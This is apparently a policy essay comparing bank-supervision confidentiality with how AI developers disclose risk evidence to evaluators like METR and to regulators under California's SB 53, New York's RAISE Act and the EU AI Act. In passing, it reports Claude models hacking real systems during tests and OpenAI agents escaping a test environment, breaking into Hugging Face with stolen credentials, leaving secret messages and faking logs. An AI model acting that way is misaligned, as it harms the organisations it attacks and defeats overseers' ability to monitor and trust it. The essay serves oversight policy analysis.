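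Critical Mass pointed out that the NRC could have ordered INPO to produce the reports. The majority replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. The dissenters, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that suppliers could now make information confidential merely by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

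For the next 27 years, a company could get better protection in that court by volunteering information than by waiting for an order. The Supreme Court removed most of that difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store took in from food stamps. The justices held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

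*Argus Leader* gives companies outside banking fairly strong protection for what they tell a regulator, whether they do so voluntarily or because they must. This protection is narrower than Exemption 8 because it covers information that comes from the company, not officials' own opinions. Courts have disagreed about what harm an agency must now foresee before it withholds such information.

INPO gained access to plants by keeping its findings secret, but secrecy gave it no way to make a utility act on them. It had criticized the running of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988, INPO told the utility's board that its managers were still not dealing with the causes, and the top executives soon left. By then the plant had been closed for about 10 months and could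 not reopen without the NRC's permission.

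## What have AI developers shown outside evaluators under contract?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models and reviews developers' accounts of their own risks. Like INPO in the nuclear industry, it has access to companies only with their consent, but unlike INPO it publishes its conclusions. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

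The terms vary by project, and METR usually states them at the top of its reports. Readers can therefore roughly compare what Anthropic showed METR in 2026 with what it made public.

### A review of one internal document

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a fuller internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions.

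The evaluators' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

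Anthropic had therefore shown METR evidence against itself and let METR tell the public which way that evidence pointed. Readers still cannot judge how bad the examples were. Like a bank examiner who has read only the bank's internal audit, the reviewers had no interviews or raw records that might reveal what the internal report left out.

METR will contradict a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had come out since the report.

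### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment went much deeper. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a company whose models help build better models could soon move too fast for anyone to oversee. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

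Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information itself.

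METR could still publish its main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The public evidence supports a much vaguer conclusion. It comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks that might slow its research. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That is a natural reading, but only METR and Anthropic can check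 it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also narrowed the work while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Unlike a bank under examination, Anthropic could cancel part of the review, and it dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion.

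METR disclosed two reasons it might be less candid. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What Anthropic wrote in private

Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August risk report for this project too, and the two versions can be compared on one point. The public version described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

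METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

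Researchers have no comparable evidence for banks, because what banks tell examiners stays confidential. The Anthropic evidence fits the candor argument, since the company was franker in private than in public about the same question in the same month. But it is one sentence in one report, and Anthropic may have been franker in private because its own managers needed an honest estimate, whether or not METR would see it.

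The comparison also became public, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. So Anthropic probably agreed to the release of something mildly embarrassing while holding back details that might help a competitor.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence METR could use. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also redacted nothing from the October review of misalignment. It redacted heavily only on how fast its research was going and why.

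That makes Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the details, that they could accelerate other AI developers, fairly believable. Much of what it withheld may have been good news for the company, whereas a bank wants examination findings kept secret mostly because bad news frightens depositors and investors.

### Who else may see the evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote to Byrne that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

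Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the report in confidence by December 11. If Anthropic is worried only about rivals, a copy that stays with the committee should be acceptable. But Anthropic might doubt that the committee would keep it confidential, since another Commons committee published the leaked report on Royal Bank of Scotland in 2018.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had already objected to settling questions about risk this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has an established method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A financial auditor's opinion is useful to people who never see the accounts because they can look up the standards the auditor applies. An AI evaluator has no such standards, so its opinion depends much more on its own judgment. Cotra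 argues that the field cannot develop standards if the evidence stays secret.

This is a good argument for publishing more, but it does not show that developers would hand over the same evidence if they expected it to be published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

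### Desks, laptops and revocable access

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

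Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the rest of the terms. The team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, attorney-client material and model design information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

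These terms are clearly better for readers than a right to redact anything non-public. The November assessment provides no evidence of how they work in practice, because Anthropic still had the wider right for that assessment. The new terms might not have led to a fuller report anyway, since much of what METR had to leave out may fall within the category for model design or a similar one.

Section 1828(x) protects legal advice that banks show their supervisors, but no such law protects advice that an AI developer shows a private evaluator. If Anthropic's lawyers wrote a frank memo about its liability for an incident, the company would have good reason to withhold it from METR.

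Responding to the comparison with bank supervisors, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building where some of those people also have desks.

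Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It cannot order the company to change anything and has no legal right to stay. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR publicly criticized the February and August risk reports, which is evidence against the charge, but a friendly evaluator might still be slow to suspect a company of hiding something.

Money is a more obvious problem in Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture, which it is also paying to embed evaluators. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

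A developer must also consider whether an evaluator can protect the developer's secrets from theft, as American banks did after hackers broke into the OCC's email. METR (2026) wrote in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and that its researchers use code names for unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and that others had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

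### The incident that turned up in the files

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests.

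Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records to share with METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic notified those affected, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic learned of the fourth incident only when it had to gather the files for someone else. METR did not catch the company hiding anything, and nobody had to persuade it to confess. Banks may also discover problems when they assemble documents for an examination. An evaluator that asks for complete records rather than a summary can therefore bring out problems that even a candid company would not disclose because it had not noticed them.

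### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company gets much of its information from employees, who have more to lose than the company does. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

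OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the violations, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

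Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

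None of this proves that OpenAI punished anyone for being candid with an evaluator. Only Korbak connected his dismissal to METR, and his account could be accurate even if he had broken a reasonable rule, for example by sending METR something that its agreement with OpenAI did not cover. OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to tell. OpenAI also worked with critics. It let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and they published the gaps they found, as Bot Mutiny reported.

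The dismissals show how exposed an employee is under such an arrangement. The company agrees to let the evaluator in, but it also writes the rules on sensitive information, decides whether someone has broken them, and can fire that person. An employee who is unsure whether the agreement covers a document can easily stay safe by saying nothing. Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many reports after a court case in which nobody was penalized, so a few dismissals with no clear explanation could plausibly have a similar effect. No figures show whether OpenAI's staff now tell METR less.

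Bank employees have more protection than an AI developer's staff who speak to a private evaluator. A federal law, 12 U.S.C. 1831j, bars a bank from firing someone for giving its regulator information about a possible violation of the law. A private evaluator is not a regulator, so the developer's staff would have to rely on any protection promised by the company or provided by a more general law.

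### Access, project by project

The table lists the access that METR or the companies have reported for some of METR's main projects. A dash means they reported no access of that kind, though there may have been some.

| Project | Weights | Reasoning traces | Internal documents and data | Staff interviews | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | – | – | Unredacted drafts and other internal material | Yes, plus written answers | – |
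| Pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | – | Yes, unedited, from top internal models | Non-public evidence about the control of AI agents | – | – |
| Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | No | No | The internal report only | No | Only what the report contained |
| Anthropic's research speed, August–October 2026 | – | – | Private risk report, with data on computing power, benchmarks and staff | About 15 | – |
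| METR's team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | – | – | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Staff encouraged to talk freely | METR is to assess incidents |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, 2026 | – | – | – | Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job | METR investigated the incident |

The earliest project in the table was already fairly open. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk that models might undermine people's work, Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. In a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and said publicly whether each cut was appropriate. For its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, however, METR used non-public evidence without assessing whether Anthropic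 was right to withhold it from the public.

Reasoning traces have become easier to get. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it had no access to the model's raw reasoning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI researchers worked together to study the raw reasoning of a newer model, o3.

No developer appears to have given METR a copy of unpublished weights. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. Anyone can download those models' weights, so METR could examine them as closely as it liked, but it could not interview the developers' staff or read their internal records.

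Because the terms vary so much, a company can truthfully say that outsiders reviewed its work whether they read one document or spent eleven weeks in its offices. AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale that would show the difference. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves a time-limited audit of an AI system, and the highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors.

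Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and interviews for METR's 2025 review. METR said its practices in that review would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

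## What do AI developers have to tell governments, and is it kept secret?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so developers' main legal duties to report on their models come from the states. California passed the first of these state laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials demand documents and access to a model. The American and British governments also test models, but only with the developers' agreement.

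### What California asks for

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they cut and why.

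AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes two further duties to report confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for both kinds of report.

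On the incident form, a developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A bank sends its examiners far more information before a routine visit.

If a company does no risk assessments, it has none to summarize. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, and the state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can commit to little in it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty of this kind, without minimum standards for the assessment, encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's model makes the same choice by doing only the rough study.

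The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. The changes gave companies more secrecy and less reason to fear being caught concealing something. By the earlier calculation, secrecy makes a firm more open with the government only if concealment is costly, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

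### A breach that nobody had to report

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company probably had no duty to tell California. Arnold and Llerena explain that the laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." It excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it.

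The breach injured nobody, so only the fourth definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that they doubted it did, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. At a hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception easier to show, but someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk increased. The findings also reveal a flaw in the definition, because a state may need a detailed investigation to find out whether a company should have sent it a short form.

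OpenAI's contract with its evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, limited them to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. The evaluators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. So neither California's law nor the contract required OpenAI to explain what it knew and when. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

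In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). In November, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

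*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while letting the government check their claims. So far, the government's ability to check is limited. Cal OES must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, demand its documents or question its staff.

### How well California keeps a secret

Under California's SB 53, the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports, whistleblowers' reports, or developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Within the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), only staff with a specific need may see those summaries.

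The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a company that volunteers something less serious may not get it. If OpenAI had sent Cal OES a confidential account of the Hugging Face breach, a journalist could have argued that the exemption did not apply. OpenAI would then have needed a more general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. The law gives the least clear protection to near misses, which a candid company would report without being asked. The nuclear industry had the opposite incentive after *Critical Mass*, which gave voluntary reports stronger protection than compulsory ones.

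SB 53 creates no privilege against disclosure in lawsuits, so a plaintiff could ask the developer for its copy of an incident report. California has a general privilege for information that officials receive in confidence, but only the government can claim it, and a judge can usually weigh it against the need for the evidence. SB 53 also does not preserve attorney-client privilege for legal advice that a developer shows the state.

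Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they don't have to get a promise of confidentiality first. The permission to share doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticize restrictions like this because those summaries may matter most for national security.

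SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not mention private evaluators, so it would not clearly protect someone in Korbak's position who talked to METR.

### An AI office inside a bank supervisor

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

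The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks. Large developers will pay for the office, much as banks pay for their supervisors. The office is still small and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since begun registering developers, and the attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

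The department's strong secrecy statute for banks does not extend to the office. Section 36 of New York's Banking Law makes examination reports and related correspondence confidential and shields them from subpoenas, unless the superintendent decides that publication would serve justice and the public. The RAISE Act is instead part of the General Business Law, and its own protection is mainly an exemption from the state's public-records law.

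Even that exemption seems to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but section 1422 imposes the duty to send them. California's equivalent duty is in its transparency section, which corresponds to New York's section 1421, so the drafters probably copied California's reference without adjusting it. A court might well read the exemption as the drafters intended, but a developer's lawyer would want the legislature to fix it first.

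New York's office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The shared copies stay exempt from New York's records law, but New York cannot exempt them from another state's records law or from the federal Freedom of Information Act. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share the reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

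The choice of department may also have given developers an unintended protection. Section 1828(x), the federal provision that lets banks show supervisors legal advice without waiving privilege, covers "any person" who submits information to a state bank supervisor in the course of "any supervisory or regulatory process". The Department of Financial Services is a state bank supervisor, so an AI developer could argue that the section protects a privileged memo it sends there. But Congress was plainly thinking of financial supervision, and no court seems to have considered the argument, so a cautious lawyer would not rely on it to protect an important memo.

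### Brussels can demand the model

The EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

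The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary 2025 code of practice does. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so an incident with an unreleased model could raise the same doubts as in California.

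The AI Office has powers that no American state has given its AI regulator. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. A demand under Article 91 has to specify what the office wants, so officials, like bank examiners, still have to know what to ask for.

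Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses these demands or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if only through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could pay up to $300 million for an incomplete answer to the AI Office, compared with $1 million for a misleading statement in California.

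Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and public security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. They must delete data when they no longer need it, whereas American bank supervisors can keep files for decades.

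The EU's law on public access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but documents covered by them can still be released if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court in *Baumeister* presumed that a firm's business secrets lose their protection after five years, and it might apply similar reasoning to an AI developer's file.

Protection for legal advice is also weak. In competition investigations, EU courts protect advice from independent European lawyers but not from a company's own staff lawyers. If they applied the same rule to the AI Office's investigations, the office could demand a staff lawyer's memo about an incident. An American plaintiff might then argue that the company waived privilege by handing it over.

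### Government testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American government's main contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026, NIST announced expanded agreements with developers that let the government evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

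Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, also depends on developers' consent. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had let the institute's testers try models without their usual refusals and read the reasoning of a system that monitors for misuse.

This is unusually deep access to model internals, and developers probably grant it partly because neither institute can fine them. It is much less useful for finding out about incidents. Testers can see what a model can do by running it without safeguards, but to learn what has happened inside the company, the institutes depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

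Both institutes are public bodies, so journalists can request their records. CAISI can withhold a company's confidential commercial information under Exemption 4, the clause at issue in *Argus Leader*. Federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime. British law exempts information that a public body received in confidence if releasing it would allow the supplier to sue. A private evaluator like METR is not subject to such requests.

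### No results to judge yet

None of the confidential reporting has produced public results yet. California's first annual summary of incidents, with names removed, is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

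Outsiders can check only whether developers meet their duties to publish. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments that it had committed to, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Nobody outside the state government can see whether the quarterly summaries arrive, so outsiders could not make a similar accusation about those.

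### Compared with a bank

| | US bank supervision | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union | CAISI and the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | All records, and staff under oath | None for Cal OES in SB 53 | No right to inspect in the reporting rules | Documents, information and model access | None |
| Duty to volunteer | Specific events | Four kinds of incident, and summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, but faster | Serious incidents | None, unless the agreement adds one |
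| Exempt from records requests | Yes, under Exemption 8 | Yes, for required reports | Yes, with a doubtful reference for summaries | Partly, subject to the public interest | Partly, under general exemptions |
| Protected in lawsuits | Examiners' opinions, unless there is good cause | Only by general rules | Only by general rules | Only by general rules | Only by general rules |
| Legal advice stays privileged | Yes, under section 1828(x) | No provision | Arguable, but untested | No provision | No provision |
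| Gag on the firm | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the agreement |
| Limits on sharing among agencies | Supervisory purposes, or an approved request | Few for incident reports; summaries are not on the list | Few | Confidentiality continues; foreign regulators need an arrangement | Depends on the agreement |

The states copied the easiest part of the legal protection for what banks tell examiners, the exemption from public records requests. They left out most of what makes a bank answer its examiner, as well as protection in lawsuits, which may matter more to a company that expects its victims to sue. By contrast, the EU has strong powers to demand information but offers no special protection if that information later turns up in an American court.

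No AI law stops a developer from publishing its own reports to the government. That suits laws meant to inform the public, but it could lead to unraveling, where firms disclose information because withholding it looks bad. A large customer or insurer could ask to see a developer's incident reports before signing a contract, and would probably take a refusal as a bad sign.

### What a developer's lawyer would advise

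A lawyer whose only aim was to limit the company's legal risk would tell it to meet every deadline and send California and New York no more than the form requires. The lawyer would advise it to describe incidents using only facts that a plaintiff could get anyway, and to keep its lawyers' analysis of what went wrong out of all these reports. The lawyer would also suggest having outside lawyers write anything sensitive that the AI Office might demand.

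The lawyer would be especially wary of near misses. Reporting one to Cal OES earns the company no leniency, and the report may not qualify for secrecy and could reach an attorney general looking for a case. If officials ought to know about a near miss, the lawyer might suggest a phone call. The lawyer would advise answering each of the AI Office's questions completely, because of the fines, but would see no need to volunteer more. CAISI and the British institute could have generous access to the models, because a test creates fewer awkward documents than an internal investigation.

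Companies do not always follow such cautious advice. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach when no law clearly required it. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, so OpenAI's part in it might well have come out anyway. Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents nine days later is better evidence of candor, because the company had gone looking for them. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

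## Which arrangement would get more candor from AI developers?

No AI developer yet answers to an official with all of a bank examiner's powers, so nobody can directly compare how much developers disclose under each arrangement. The comparison has to rest on why each might work and on what developers have done so far under weaker rules.

### The case for a supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Wills proposes applying the banking model to AI. The law he suggests would forbid activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports on the developer's tests and safety measures. They could then ask about anything that worried them, observe internal meetings and interview employees at every level. If they found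 a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

Wills expects companies to cooperate because a forthcoming company can earn lighter oversight. This lets a supervisor penalize a company without going to court. If a developer's answers about an incident seem incomplete, the supervisor can spend the next month reading logs and questioning engineers, without having to prove that anyone lied. That would take far more of the developer's time than a full answer.

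The threat is more credible if the same officials deal with the same company for years, because they learn which engineers to ask and may notice when an answer does not match the previous quarter's. With only a handful of frontier developers, an agency could assign a permanent team to each. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. By comparison, METR's study of Anthropic's research speed used the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks.

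Wills also warns that officials might defer to companies that could pay them much more, or use their discretion arbitrarily. Deference would encourage candor, since a developer would have little to fear from reporting bad news, though the supervisor may not act on it. Arbitrary decisions would discourage candor, because a developer could not predict whether an admission would lead to a phone call or a delayed release, and a cautious company would plan for the delay.

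His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision should be used only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, and that frontier AI is such a case. This argument is about balancing risk against innovation, and it could be right even if developers told their supervisors only what they had to.

### The case for a private evaluator

An evaluator such as METR cannot fine a developer or delay a model, so the developer risks less by giving it bad news. Its staff also do work similar to that of the people they question. A researcher can show them a half-finished experiment and expect them to see why the result is ambiguous, whereas an official might record it as a finding.

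The developer may also benefit from a credible outsider's approval. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar public offerings, appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety. An evaluator's approval is valuable only if the evaluator sometimes publicly refuses it, so publication gives METR leverage over companies it cannot punish. Publication also makes it riskier for developers to tell METR anything, so its contracts let them remove some of the evidence.

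A larger weakness of contracts is that developers choose whether to sign them. A company with something to hide can refuse, or hire a less demanding evaluator. What Anthropic showed METR is therefore a poor guide to what the whole industry would disclose under contracts. A supervisor would have to deal with even the companies that least wanted it there.

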